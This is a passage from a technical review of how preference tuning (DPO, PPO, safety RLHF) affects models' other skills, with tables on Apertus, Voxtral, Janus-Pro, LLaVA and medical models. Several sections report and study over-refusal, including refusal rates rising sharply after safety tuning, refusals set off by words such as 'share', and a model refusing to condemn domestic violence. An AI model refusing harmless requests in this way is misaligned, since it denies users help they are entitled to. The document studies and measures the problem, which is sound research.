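| SQuADv2, questions on a passage | 13.5 | 30.8 | 31.9 | 19.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sentence's ending | 71.4 | 66.9 | 75.8 | 72.8 |

For the 8B model, 28 of the 37 scores rose and 8 fell; for the 70B model, 27 rose and 9 fell. The gains were smaller on the held-out tests, which the team did not use to choose checkpoints. Most of these tests cover subjects close to those of the DPO prompts, so they are weak evidence about skills the model was not tuned for.

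Part of the improvement from DPO reverses losses from the previous stage, RLVR. RLVR had lowered the 8B model's score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 50.8 to 27.6, and DPO raised it to 75.5. That gain accounts for 1.3 points of the 5.5-point rise in the 8B model's average. The 70B model's score on a test of cultural knowledge fell from 75.6 after SFT to 55.3 after RLVR, then rose to 77.1 after DPO. The model probably had this knowledge throughout, since it is unlikely to have lost so much and then relearned it from general preferences.

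Answer length may explain some of the losses. The 70B model's replies on three conversation tests grew from an average of 253 tokens to 495 during preference tuning. SQuADv2 compares the words of an answer with those of a short reference answer, so extra words lower the score. The 8B model's replies became slightly shorter, and its SQuADv2 score rose.

Length cannot explain the drop on HellaSwag, because the model didn't have to write anything. The team compared the probabilities it assigned to the given endings. The 8B model lost 4.5 points and the 70B model lost 3.0, more than chance would normally produce on a test with about 10,000 questions. But DPO directly changes the probabilities a model assigns to texts, so even this loss may reflect changed preferences among phrasings more than weaker understanding.

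The largest change is in refusals, which the average does not include. On a set of prompts that resemble harmful requests but are mostly harmless, the refusal rate rose from 7.6% to 79.0% for the 8B model and from 24.7% to 67.6% for the 70B model. Some of the prompts should be refused, so Xu and colleagues regard only the trend as meaningful. At least a tenth of the DPO prompts came from safety datasets.

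### Long documents, images and audio in the same models

The preference tuning clearly did not target long documents. During online DPO, prompts and answers were each limited to 2,048 tokens, and the offline stage for the 70B model had a limit of 4,096. Xu and colleagues tested the models on up to 256,000 tokens with RULER, in which the model must find facts hidden in long texts, and on up to 128,000 with HELMET, which uses more realistic tasks.

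| Test at about 128,000 tokens | 8B before | 8B after DPO | 70B before | 70B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 60.1 | 61.5 | 66.0 | 65.9 |
| HELMET | 19.7 | 23.1 | 34.7 | 42.1 |

DPO left RULER scores level or slightly higher at this length and raised HELMET scores. The HELMET gain may partly reflect a change of style, since some HELMET tasks require written answers. After ordinary SFT on shorter texts, however, the 8B model scored 18.9 on RULER at this length, compared with 61.5 for the base model, and it recovered only after another round of SFT, this time on long texts. Omitting a skill from the training data therefore did far more damage during SFT than during DPO, at least in this sequence of stages.

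DPO did not target image or audio skills either, but the team publishes those scores only for the finished models. Apertus 1.5 8B is competitive with other fully open models at reading documents and weak at classifying vocal sounds. Without scores from before DPO, these results do not show whether it helped or harmed either skill.

Anyone could find out without training a model, because Xu and colleagues released the checkpoints from each stage and their image and audio tests. For the 8B model, the right comparison is between the RLVR and DPO checkpoints, because the finished model went through another stage after DPO. The finished 70B model is the DPO checkpoint.

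Such a test would need to check the format of the answers. Xu and colleagues also tested EuroVLM-9B, another open model, on questions about science diagrams. It scored 15.8%, mainly because it answered in prose instead of with an option letter. When a more lenient script graded the same answers, the score rose to 64.3%. The 70B Apertus model may have a similar problem with audio. It scored 5% on a six-way choice between vocal sounds, where random guessing would give 16.7%.

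### Speech models

*Voxtral* (Liu, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports scores from before and after this kind of tuning for two speech models, Voxtral Mini and Voxtral Small, which take audio input and answer in text. Their developer, Mistral AI, tuned both with ordinary and online DPO. A text-only reward model ranked the answers using a transcript in place of the audio. It could penalize an answer that did not fit the spoken words, but it had no access to tone of voice or background noise.

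The first two columns show a language model's grades for answers to questions about recordings. The last column shows the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing or added words per 100 words of speech.

| Model | Helpful answers (%) | Grade (0 to 5) | Word error rate, short English clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Mini, SFT | 83.5 | 3.92 | 6.77 |
| with ordinary DPO | 84.9 | 3.92 | 6.78 |
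| with online DPO | 85.6 | 4.08 | 6.79 |
| Voxtral Small, SFT | 86.6 | 4.16 | 6.31 |
| with ordinary DPO | 87.3 | 4.19 | 6.32 |
| with online DPO | 88.3 | 4.38 | 6.50 |

Online DPO improved answers more than ordinary DPO did, but in Voxtral Small it increased transcription errors by about two per thousand words. Mistral therefore kept the SFT version of Voxtral Small as the default, but released Voxtral Mini with online DPO. The report gives no margin of error for the word error rates, so this increase may be partly noise. Differences on the other tasks, which included speech translation and text-only tests, were not significant.

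This is at most a small alignment tax. Transcription has a single correct output, so a more conversational style would not help and could add stray words. The reward model also gave no incentive to preserve transcription accuracy, since it scored answers and already received the correct words as input.

*Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025) describes a model that answers spoken questions with alternating text and audio tokens. When its developers applied DPO to all the tokens, the text and speech sometimes no longer matched. They suspect that DPO had partly damaged the model's ability to generate voice tokens.

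Their remedy was to leave audio tokens out of the loss, so that the log-probability of each answer is a sum over its text tokens only:

loss = −log σ( β · [ Σ log(π/π₀) over text tokens of y⁺ − Σ log(π/π₀) over text tokens of y⁻ ] )

Training then no longer directly raises or lowers the probability of any audio token, though it can still affect speech through the shared weights. The developers also started DPO from an earlier SFT checkpoint because a second round of SFT had strengthened some abilities and damaged others.

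Preference pairs can also train a model to distinguish what is in the audio from what is in the picture. *Don't Let the Video Speak* (2026) addresses models that report sounds suggested by the picture but absent from the audio, such as a dog barking. The method replaces a video's soundtrack with one from another clip and prompts the model to describe the sound. The chosen answer describes the new soundtrack, and the rejected answer describes the picture. Other pairs keep the description fixed and change the soundtrack, which trains the model to give the description a lower probability when the sound does not support it.

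In the first kind of pair, the rejected answer describes the video accurately and is wrong only because the question was about sound. If the model generalized too broadly from these pairs, it would become less likely to describe what a video shows. Testing ordinary video description before and after training would detect this.

### Image generation in Janus-Pro

Janus-Pro uses the same language model to answer questions about images and to generate them. Rao and Rachuri tuned it with DPO on image questions, on image generation, and on both tasks at once. Each of the 288 pairs for generation had a real photograph as the chosen image and one of Janus-Pro's own pictures as the rejected one.

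The understanding score is the six-point count of correct details. The generation score is CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt. The table shows the starting scores and the changes after DPO.

| Preference data | 7B: details | 7B: CLIPScore | 1B: details | 1B: CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | 2.49 | 26.87 | 2.57 | 25.10 |
| Image questions | +0.26 | −0.05 | +0.38 | −0.25 |
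| Image generation | +0.01 | −0.13 | −0.01 | −0.97 |
| Both, equal weight | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.15 | −0.46 |
| Both, with balanced gradients | +0.01 | +0.15 | +0.18 | −0.71 |

DPO on image questions improved the 7B model's answers and had no detectable effect on the images it generated (p = 0.86). Part of the gain came from longer answers, but accuracy also rose on VQAv2, where answers are short, from 82.7% to 83.4%. Training on image questions and image generation together erased the gain in the 7B model but preserved some of it in the 1B model.

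Rao and Rachuri attribute the interference to the number of tokens. Janus-Pro represents each image as a 24 by 24 grid of 576 tokens, while a written answer has about 30 to 100. The DPO loss sums log-probabilities over all tokens, so an image contributes many more terms to the gradient, which determines the direction and size of the change to the weights. An image has about 9 times as many tokens as an average answer of 65 tokens, but the measured gradients for generation were about 14 times as large as those for understanding at 7B and 11 times as large at 1B. Rao and Rachuri therefore suggest that each image token also has a somewhat larger effect than a text token.

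The two gradients were almost exactly perpendicular, so a small step for one task barely affects the other. But if the understanding gradient has length 1 and the generation gradient has length 14, their sum points only 4 degrees away from the generation gradient. The training also capped the length of the combined gradient and used AdamW, an optimizer that scales its steps to the recent size of the gradients. Both can shrink the part of each step that serves understanding.

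The imbalance is probably not the whole explanation. Rao and Rachuri corrected it by giving image questions about 93% of the weight, which made the two contributions equal. If the imbalance had been the only problem, most of the 0.26-point gain should have returned. The three versions of this correction recovered only 0.01 to 0.04 points at 7B, and none of these gains was significant. The imbalance was also similar at both model sizes, yet the smaller model kept part of its gain without any correction.

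Training on pictures alone also failed. The loss stayed at 0.691, almost exactly DPO's starting value of 0.693. Rao and Rachuri argue that the quality of a picture depends on all of its tokens together, so the probabilities of single tokens hardly distinguish a good picture from a bad one. If they are right, the generation pairs in joint training added large gradients with little useful information.

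The samples are small. Each CLIPScore is based on 200 pictures per run, with three runs for the tuned models and one for the original. Based on the reported standard errors, a difference would have to be about 0.6 to be significant in an unpaired comparison. The finding of "no effect" at 7B therefore rules out a large loss but not a modest one, and the 1B model's loss of 0.25 after DPO on image questions is also too small to distinguish from noise. Even the main gain in understanding (p = 0.005) is not significant after correcting for the study's 27 comparisons.

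The result may also depend on the design of Janus-Pro, which uses one encoder to read images and a separate system of tokens to generate them. Rao and Rachuri expect stronger conflict in models that connect the two tasks more closely, such as Chameleon and Emu3, but did not test these models.

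## What do safety tuning and specialist preference data cost?

Preference tuning raised most of the Apertus models' text scores but also made them refuse far more borderline requests. Similarly, safety tuning usually changes vision-language models' general visual scores by only a few points, but it may make them refuse many harmless requests (over-refusal). In a few runs, visual or mathematical test scores also fell noticeably. DPO improved answers to questions about medical images, but no more reliably than SFT did.

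### Why refusals can rise while perception stays the same

In a typical hallucination pair, both answers address the question but describe the image differently. In many safety pairs, the chosen answer refuses and the rejected one complies. Refusing requires very little information from the image, so a model can lower its loss by refusing whenever it detects something that often accompanies harmful requests, such as a weapon in the image or a particular word in the question.

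*ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses to write an article condemning domestic violence because the attached image is disturbing. Such a model may have recognized the scene correctly. Its scores on tests like GQA would hardly change, because neutral questions about ordinary photographs would rarely trigger the refusal.

An experiment with SFT shows this pattern clearly. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) built VLGuard, a set of 2,000 images with about 3,000 instructions and answers. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on it, with and without 5,000 ordinary training examples added. They measured over-refusal with XSTest, a text-only set of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 harmful ones.

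| Training data | Harmless XSTest requests answered (%) | Harmful XSTest requests answered (%) | Requests about harmful images answered (%) | Average of visual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-1.5-7B) | 91.2 | 26.5 | 72.6 | 61.4 |
| VLGuard only | 41.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.6 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 LLaVA examples | 80.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 62.8 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 text-only examples | 81.1 | 8.5 | 0.8 | 61.5 |

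When trained on safety data alone, the model refused more than half of the harmless requests, but its average visual score, the only general score in this comparison, did not fall. Adding ordinary examples to the training data restored most of the model's helpfulness, even when those examples contained no images.

The size of the remaining loss in helpfulness depends on the baseline. Vicuna, the text model inside LLaVA, answered 74.0% of the harmless requests and 9.5% of the harmful ones. Visual instruction tuning made it more willing to answer both. The version with 5,000 LLaVA examples answered fewer harmless requests than LLaVA, but it answered more harmless requests and fewer harmful ones than Vicuna.

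### Over-refusal on images

Over-refusal looks much worse in *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which used harmless questions about images to test models trained on VLGuard. Adding VLGuard to LLaVA-1.5-7B's training mixture raised the model's refusal rate from 0.4% to 4.5% on VLGuard's own harmless questions, and from 14.7% to 68.7% on harmless questions from another dataset, SPA-VL. A test drawn from the same source as the training data can therefore miss most of the over-refusal.

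The same model's visual scores changed little. VQAv2 fell from 78.5 to 78.2 and TextVQA from 58.2 to 57.8, while ScienceQA fell 1.2 points and VizWiz, which uses photographs taken by blind people, rose 2.9.

Chen and colleagues traced part of the over-refusal to single words. In VLGuard, only harmful requests begin with "share", while more than 80% of the harmless ones begin with "what". When they reworded VLGuard's harmless questions to begin with "Share", the tuned model's refusal rate rose from 4.5% to 91.8%, while the original LLaVA's stayed at 0.4%. Hiding the word from the tuned model made a refusal less likely, which suggests that the model had learned to react to the word itself.

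They also tried negative preference optimization (NPO), a relative of DPO that treats unsafe examples as rejected answers and uses no chosen answers. Because NPO doesn't train the model on refusals, the model is less likely to associate them with particular words. NPO kept refusals on the SPA-VL questions at 16.6% and cut unsafe answers on VLGuard from 64.3% to 2.5%. The VQAv2 score fell to 77.3, a drop about one point larger than with SFT. However, 46% of the NPO model's replies to harmful requests were irrelevant, which is safe but worse than a clear refusal.

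### DPO and PPO on the same safety preferences

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built *SPA-VL*, also a large preference dataset, from 12 models' answers to questions about images, nearly half of them unsafe. GPT-4V then chose between pairs of answers based on both harmlessness and helpfulness. The researchers tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO and with PPO on about 30,000 or 90,000 pairs, updating the language model and the connector.

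| Test | Before | DPO, 30,000 | PPO, 30,000 | DPO, 90,000 | PPO, 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval, unsafe answers (%) | 44.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| POPE (F1) | 85.9 | 78.6 | 82.8 | 80.3 | 82.1 |
| GQA | 62.0 | 58.0 | 61.0 | 58.6 | 60.7 |
| VQAv2 | 76.7 | 74.4 | 76.3 | 75.2 | 75.9 |
| TextVQA | 46.1 | 43.1 | 44.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| ScienceQA | 70.4 | 69.3 | 69.7 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| VizWiz | 54.0 | 57.0 | 58.1 | 57.7 | 57.3 |
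| SEED-Bench | 60.5 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.8 | 60.3 |
| MMBench | 64.8 | 63.4 | 64.4 | 64.5 | 63.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that general ability did not significantly decline. That conclusion fits PPO better than DPO, which lost 7 points on POPE and 4 on GQA when trained on 30,000 pairs. Tripling the data did not increase those losses. PPO scored higher than DPO on all eight general tests with 30,000 pairs, but on only four with 90,000. PPO also used half DPO's learning rate, so the algorithm may not explain the whole difference.

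The pattern suggests that answering style affected the scores. The short-answer tests GQA, VQAv2 and TextVQA all fell under DPO, while the multiple-choice SEED-Bench stayed about the same. The chosen answers in SPA-VL were on average about a fifth longer than the rejected ones, which could encourage wordier replies. The gain on VizWiz may have a related cause. Some of its questions can't be answered from the picture, so a model that declines more often after tuning could score higher without any improvement in its visual ability.

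The experiment doesn't show how often the tuned models refused harmless requests. Helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4, rose with more data. On the dataset's helpfulness questions, the model tuned with PPO on 90,000 pairs won 71% of its comparisons against GPT-4V, counting only cases where both answers were safe. Bare refusals should rarely win such comparisons, so the model is unlikely to have refused everything, but it may still have refused some harmless requests.

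### Separate rewards for helpfulness and safety

A single preference label forces annotators to weigh two goals at once. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that an answer can become safer through over-refusal while becoming less useful. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, therefore labeled each pair twice, once for helpfulness and once for safety. They trained a reward model R on the helpfulness labels and a cost model C on the safety labels, where a cost above zero means a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning then raises the average reward, J_R, while holding the average cost, J_C, to a limit of zero:

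min over π, max over λ ≥ 0 of [ −J_R + λ · J_C ]

The multiplier λ sets how heavily training penalizes harm. It rises while the average harm score is above the limit and falls once the score is below it.

In an invented example, a user photographs some cleaning products and asks which are dangerous to mix. A refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −3, while a clear warning has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. Training on safety alone would favor the refusal because its cost is lower. The combined objective scores each answer as its reward minus λ times its cost, which gives −1 + 3λ for the refusal and 2 + λ for the warning. The warning scores higher when λ is below 1.5. Both answers are safe, so if the model's other answers are too, λ falls towards zero and training favors the warning.

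A badly chosen λ can damage the model more broadly. When Ji and colleagues kept λ fixed on Qwen2-VL-7B, the results depended heavily on its value, and extreme values produced illogical answers or gibberish. Letting λ adjust helped, but they also had to cap it because unrestricted updates could make the model collapse.

In the Safe RLHF-V paper, GPT-4o compared each tuned model's answers with those of its starting model, which scores 0.5 by definition. On the paper's own test set, tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B with PPO for safety alone gave a safety score of 0.957. Safe RLHF-V, which uses separate rewards for safety and helpfulness, scored only 0.579 on safety but 0.770 on helpfulness. With LLaVA-1.6-7B, DPO on the safety labels lowered helpfulness on MM-SafetyBench to 0.431, while Safe RLHF-V raised it to 0.704. Separate rewards can thus protect helpfulness, but with LLaVA-1.5-7B they also gave up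 much of the safety gain.

These scores measure helpfulness on safety prompts. The main comparison includes no standard visual test, so it cannot show whether the model still reads charts or recognizes objects as well as before. It also doesn't report how often the model refuses harmless requests.

### Five preference datasets compared

Wu and colleagues measured safety, over-refusal and general ability together. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 examples from their own dataset, ContraSafe-VL, then ran preference training from that shared checkpoint on each of five datasets. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B show the largest differences:

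| Qwen3-VL-8B | Safety, average of 8 tests | MMStar | RealWorldQA | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.0 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 55.2 |
| After SFT | 90.5 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 49.8 |
| then RLHF-V pairs | 90.2 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 49.3 |
| then MM-RLHF pairs | 93.0 | 71.4 | 71.0 | 44.5 |
| then SPA-VL pairs | 95.3 | 69.7 | 70.2 | 47.0 |
| then Safe RLHF-V pairs | 94.8 | 69.9 | 70.6 | 49.4 |
| then ContraSafe-VL pairs | 96.4 | 72.5 | 70.3 | 54.3 |

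Wu and colleagues report no significant degradation compared with the original models. For Qwen3-VL, this is true of the version tuned on their own dataset, but not of every version tuned on other datasets. The version tuned on MM-RLHF scored almost 11 points lower than the original on MathVision, and about half of that loss came from SFT, before any preference training. Its average across the three tests fell by only 4 points because its RealWorldQA score rose slightly.

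The other two models changed less. On Qwen2-VL-7B, no preference dataset moved the three-test average more than a point from the SFT checkpoint. InternVL3.5-8B lost 3.7 points on MathVision with SPA-VL pairs and gained 4.9 with ContraSafe-VL pairs. The models that were better at mathematics had more ability to lose, and a safety dataset that doesn't change a weak model's mathematics score may still lower a stronger model's.

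ContraSafe-VL has about 53,000 preference pairs, and it also includes 10,115 cases in which the same question appears with two pictures. A request for help planning an event is harmless by itself but may become harmful next to a photograph of a riot. For these cases the training adds a second loss, which compares pictures instead of answers:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y|m,q)/π₀(y|m,q) ) − log( π(y|m′,q)/π₀(y|m′,q) ) ] )

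Here q is the question, m is the picture that answer y belongs to, and m′ is the other picture. Training should make a refusal more likely with the riot picture than with a harmless one, and a helpful answer less likely. Since the question is worded the same for both pictures, the model cannot reduce this loss by reacting to a word like "share".

Over-refusal rose and then fell as the amount of safety data grew. Qwen2-VL-7B refused 4.1% of harmless requests with sensitive images after training on 1,000 examples, 8.9% after 20,000 and 6.3% after the full set. Its average safety scores at those three sizes were 87.9, 95.9 and 96.9. Removing the paired pictures and the loss term that used them worsened the balance between safety and over-refusal.

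The comparison still favors ContraSafe-VL because only that run used the extra loss, and because every run started from a checkpoint already trained on ContraSafe-VL answers.

Models that reason before answering face the same trade-off. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) found that safety training on a teacher model's answers can make them refuse substantially more borderline requests. *MSR-Align* (2025), which trains models on worked reasoning about safety rules, reports an average safety gain of over 30 points without degrading general reasoning. Its models ranked second on MM-Vet, ahead of models tuned on other safety datasets, which suggests that the untuned models still scored slightly higher.

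### Preference tuning for medicine

In *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether preference tuning helps medical models across several tasks within their specialty. They applied nine DPO variants to LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, both with 7-billion-parameter language models. They drew 10,000 instructions from each model's own training data and used them for both DPO and a supervised control.

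Three of the five test datasets contain questions about radiology and pathology images, one contains captions for medical images, and one contains chest X-ray reports. For captions and reports, a language model checked whether the tested model's answer supported or contradicted each statement in an expert's reference text. Completeness is the share of statements supported, and contradiction is the share contradicted. The table shows three of the nine variants.

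| Model and training | Questions (% correct) | Caption completeness | Caption contradiction | Report completeness | Report contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 38.7 | 9.1 | 19.6 | 15.8 | 11.9 |
| SFT | 41.0 | 9.7 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 13.6 |
| DPO, GPT-4o adds errors to the rejected answer | 41.3 | 12.2 | 13.9 | 11.0 | 12.4 |
| DPO, model's own best and worst answers | 39.0 | 9.1 | 19.8 | 18.3 | 12.0 |
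| DPO, same answer with clear and noisy image | 40.0 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 12.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 49.1 | 21.0 | 29.6 | 21.8 | 23.1 |
| SFT | 51.9 | 21.0 | 27.2 | 21.9 | 22.8 |
| DPO, GPT-4o adds errors to the rejected answer | 53.2 | 21.5 | 26.9 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| DPO, model's own best and worst answers | 52.7 | 21.0 | 26.8 | 22.1 | 21.6 |
| DPO, same answer with clear and noisy image | 49.6 | 22.3 | 24.7 | 22.8 | 23.0 |

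Every DPO variant raised accuracy on the questions, by 0.3 to 4.1 points. But SFT raised it too, and on each model five of the nine variants scored below SFT. Kim and colleagues report only the average across the three question datasets.

The gains did not carry over to all the writing tasks. Seven of the nine variants made LLaVA-Med's X-ray reports less complete, some by about 5 points. SFT caused nearly the same loss, so DPO is probably not the cause. The completeness of HuatuoGPT-Vision's reports changed by a point or less. Kim and colleagues note that many of the differences on these tasks were no larger than the variation between runs.

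Two experts also reviewed 40 captions and 40 reports each from LLaVA-Med and three tuned versions. Severe misreadings of the image appeared in 82.5% of the original model's captions, 85% after SFT and 50% after DPO with errors added by GPT-4o, but that DPO variant also raised minor misreadings from 7.5% to 30%. Tuned models still confused one body part with another in captions, and their reports often gave only a vague location, such as "right lung" instead of "right lower lobe". This fault appeared in 9 reports from the original model, 22 from the DPO version and 24 from the SFT version.

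More precise preference pairs helped. Kim and colleagues built 10,000 pairs around the errors the experts had found, for example by changing only "right" to "left" in the rejected answer. DPO on these pairs raised LLaVA-Med's accuracy on the questions to 45.5%, compared with 42.0% for the best earlier variant. They reported results only for the questions, so it is unclear whether the new pairs also prevent the loss in X-ray reports.

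The benchmark shows uneven effects within medicine, but all five of its datasets are medical, so it did not test whether the tuned models became worse at ordinary photographs, charts or text-only conversation.

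## Why would preference tuning affect tasks it never trained on?

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for losses on tasks a model was not tuned for. DPO may make good answers less likely along with bad ones. It may concentrate on answer pairs that are easy to tell apart. It may teach preferences about wording that do not depend on the image. Or it may change weights that other tasks also use. More than one of these could happen in the same training run. Among the experiments that tested these explanations on multimodal models, only the one on easy pairs recovered much of a large loss on general visual tests, and some of its results do not fit that explanation.

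### How a good answer can become less likely

As in the earlier kettle example, the DPO loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, because it depends only on a difference. The effect can be far larger than it was there. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −42, and β is 0.1. The loss starts at 0.693, as always. After training, the log-probabilities are −50 and −80:

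β · [ (−50 + 40) − (−80 + 42) ] = 0.1 · [ −10 + 38 ] = 2.8

−log σ(2.8) = 0.059

The loss has fallen by more than 90%, but the chosen answer is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less likely than before.

That is less serious than it may sound, because any long answer has a tiny probability to begin with. In an answer of 20 tokens, the fall in log probability averages 0.5 per token, which multiplies each token's probability by about 0.6. The harm depends on which words become more likely instead, so there is no damage if they are synonyms, but there is if they name objects that aren't in the picture.

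DPO training tends to lower the loss mainly by making the rejected answer less likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes this to the logarithm, which changes fastest near zero. Cutting a probability from 0.02 to 0.01 changes its logarithm by 0.69, while raising one from 0.50 to 0.51 changes it by only 0.02. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers reporting that DPO drove the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answer towards zero.

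The DPO loss pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up as hard as it pushes that of the rejected answer down. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the term "likelihood displacement", explains why the chosen answer's probability can still fall. Both pushes act on the same weights, so if the model represents the two answers similarly, making the rejected answer less likely also makes the chosen one less likely.

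Their measure of similarity uses hidden embeddings, the vectors from which the model predicts each next token. If a is the sum of these vectors over the chosen answer and b is the sum over the rejected one, the score is

CHES = a · b − a · a

For example, let a be (3, 1). A rejected answer with b = (3, 2) has a score of 11 − 10 = 1, and one with b = (1, 3) has a score of 6 − 10 = −4. The theory predicts that the chosen answer's probability will fall more for the first pair. Longer rejected answers tend to score higher because b is the sum of more vectors. Hallucination pairs could therefore be at risk when the rejected answer repeats the chosen one and adds an invented object.

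Razin and colleagues tested the prediction by training three text models on separate sets of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between sets. The chosen answers' log-probabilities fell more in sets with higher scores and rose in the sets with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the fall, so two answers can have similar wording without causing displacement.

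The probability can also move to answers with the opposite meaning. In one test, Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, a small text model, to prefer "No" over "Never" on a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely.

Something similar happened when Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO to refuse more harmful requests. In over 70% of the preference pairs, both answers were refusals. After training, the model's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but raised refusals less than filtering the pairs did.

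This is good evidence of causation, but it comes from text models that got worse at the task in their training data. For tuning to harm other tasks, the displacement would have to spread to other prompts. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless in that setting.

### Whether displacement makes a model ignore the image

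*ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that displacement is especially harmful in vision-language models. The chosen and rejected answers often share correct words, such as the name of an object in the picture. When DPO lowers the probability of the rejected answer, it can lower the probability of those words too. The model then relies more on what usually appears in text and less on the image, which the paper calls "visual anchor collapse".

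Their remedy weakens the push on the rejected answer once the two answers are far enough apart. Write r for an answer's reward, which is β times its log-ratio. The loss becomes

loss = −log σ( r⁺ − α · r⁻ )

The factor α is just under 1 while the gap is too small and can fall to 0.3 as the gap reaches a target. The target is 0.1 times the total number of tokens in the two answers, so it is 20 for answers totaling 200 tokens. If the rewards are +10 for the chosen answer and −20 for the rejected one, α is 0.5, which halves the push on the rejected answer relative to the push on the chosen one.

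One study tuned InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 320,000 private preference pairs, using DPO, ACPO and several other methods. Plain DPO lowered the 14B model's POPE score from 88.48 to 86.89, while ACPO raised it to 89.22. On MM-IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about images, the original model scored 0.480, the DPO version 0.500 and the ACPO version 0.570.

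On MMBench, the full ACPO method and the version with α fixed at 1, which is plain DPO, both scored 0.830. The change to the loss therefore changed the score on a hallucination test but not on this test of general visual ability. Replacing the length-based target with a fixed one lowered MMBench to 0.808 but lowered POPE only slightly, to 88.51.

The reward curves also weaken the explanation. Under DPO, the chosen answers' reward rose early in training, then fell to about +2, while the rejected answers' reward fell to −25. Under ACPO, the two rewards settled near +10 and −20. But at β = 0.1, a reward of +2 means a log-ratio of +20, so DPO lost part of its early gain but still left the chosen answers far more likely than before training. This is not likelihood displacement as Razin and colleagues define it, because their definition compares the end of training with the start.

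Huang and colleagues also measured attention, the weight the model gives to each part of its input as it writes. The ACPO model gave more attention to the image than the DPO model did, by 4.66% on average. This fits their account, although a model can give an image more attention without interpreting it more accurately.

### Overfitting to easy pairs

Qiu and colleagues blame the performance losses that plain DPO caused in their study on easy pairs, where the rejected answer is obviously wrong. They argue that the model keeps adjusting to differences it has already learned and gains little from pairs that require a close look at the image.

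To examine this, they set aside a tenth of the BPO pairs and sorted them into four groups by difficulty. They used CLIP to measure how much better the chosen answer matched the image than the rejected one did, and LLaVA-1.5-7B to measure how much more probable the chosen answer was. They also combined the two measures. A large gap between the answers meant an easy pair.

During plain DPO, rewards on the hard groups stayed below rewards on the easy ones. The gap between the easiest and hardest groups, summed over the whole run, was larger for DPO than for DA-DPO, the method Qiu and colleagues propose. Three training seeds gave nearly the same curves. Qiu and colleagues call the pattern overfitting, but almost any model would learn to separate easy pairs sooner than hard ones. The gap does not show that easy pairs damage other abilities.

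The stronger evidence comes from changing the training. DA-DPO multiplies β by a number w between 1 for the hardest pairs and 2 for the easiest:

loss = −log σ( w · β · gap )

Here "gap" is the difference between the two log-ratios. With the study's β of 0.2, the effective β is about 0.2 for hard pairs and up to 0.4 for easy pairs.

A larger β gives a pair more influence while its gap is small and less once the gap is large. The strength of the push on the gap is wβ · (1 − σ(wβ · gap)). At the start, this is 0.2 for the easiest pairs and 0.1 for the hardest. The order reverses once the gap passes about 4.4, and at a gap of 20 the push from the hardest pairs is about 27 times as strong. DA-DPO therefore learns easy pairs quickly and then largely stops training on them.

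The table shows how far each model's scores ended from where they started, using the BPO pairs.

| Model and training | GQA | SEED-Bench | MME perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, plain DPO | −16.7 | −8.3 | −101.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DA-DPO | −2.2 | −1.3 | −104.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, plain DPO | −2.1 | −14.0 | −46.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, DA-DPO | −1.5 | −6.1 | −22.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, plain DPO | −4.6 | −2.1 | −35.0 |
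| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, DA-DPO | −0.4 | −0.2 | −29.0 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B's score recovered from 45.3 to 59.8 on GQA and from 57.8 to 64.8 on SEED-Bench. Its MME perception score did not recover at all, which suggests that it fell for a different reason, possibly a change in how the model answers yes/no questions.

Part of the GQA recovery is probably unrelated to pair difficulty. The plain-DPO weights for LLaVA-1.5-7B came from BPO's developers, who used a β of 0.1. When Qiu and colleagues ran plain DPO themselves with a β of 0.4, it scored only about a point below DA-DPO on GQA, but more than 9 points below on SEED-Bench. So the benefit of treating easy and hard pairs differently is much clearer on SEED-Bench than on GQA.

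Even that benefit depended on how Qiu and colleagues estimated difficulty. They tried four combinations of a CLIP model and a vision-language model. Three gave SEED-Bench scores between 64.8 and 65.5, but a larger CLIP model with LLaVA-1.5-7B gave 56.2, below the 57.8 of the released DPO weights. This result contradicts their description of performance as similar across the combinations. With the two smaller preference datasets, where plain DPO had done less damage, DA-DPO improved GQA and SEED-Bench scores by at most 1.5 points.

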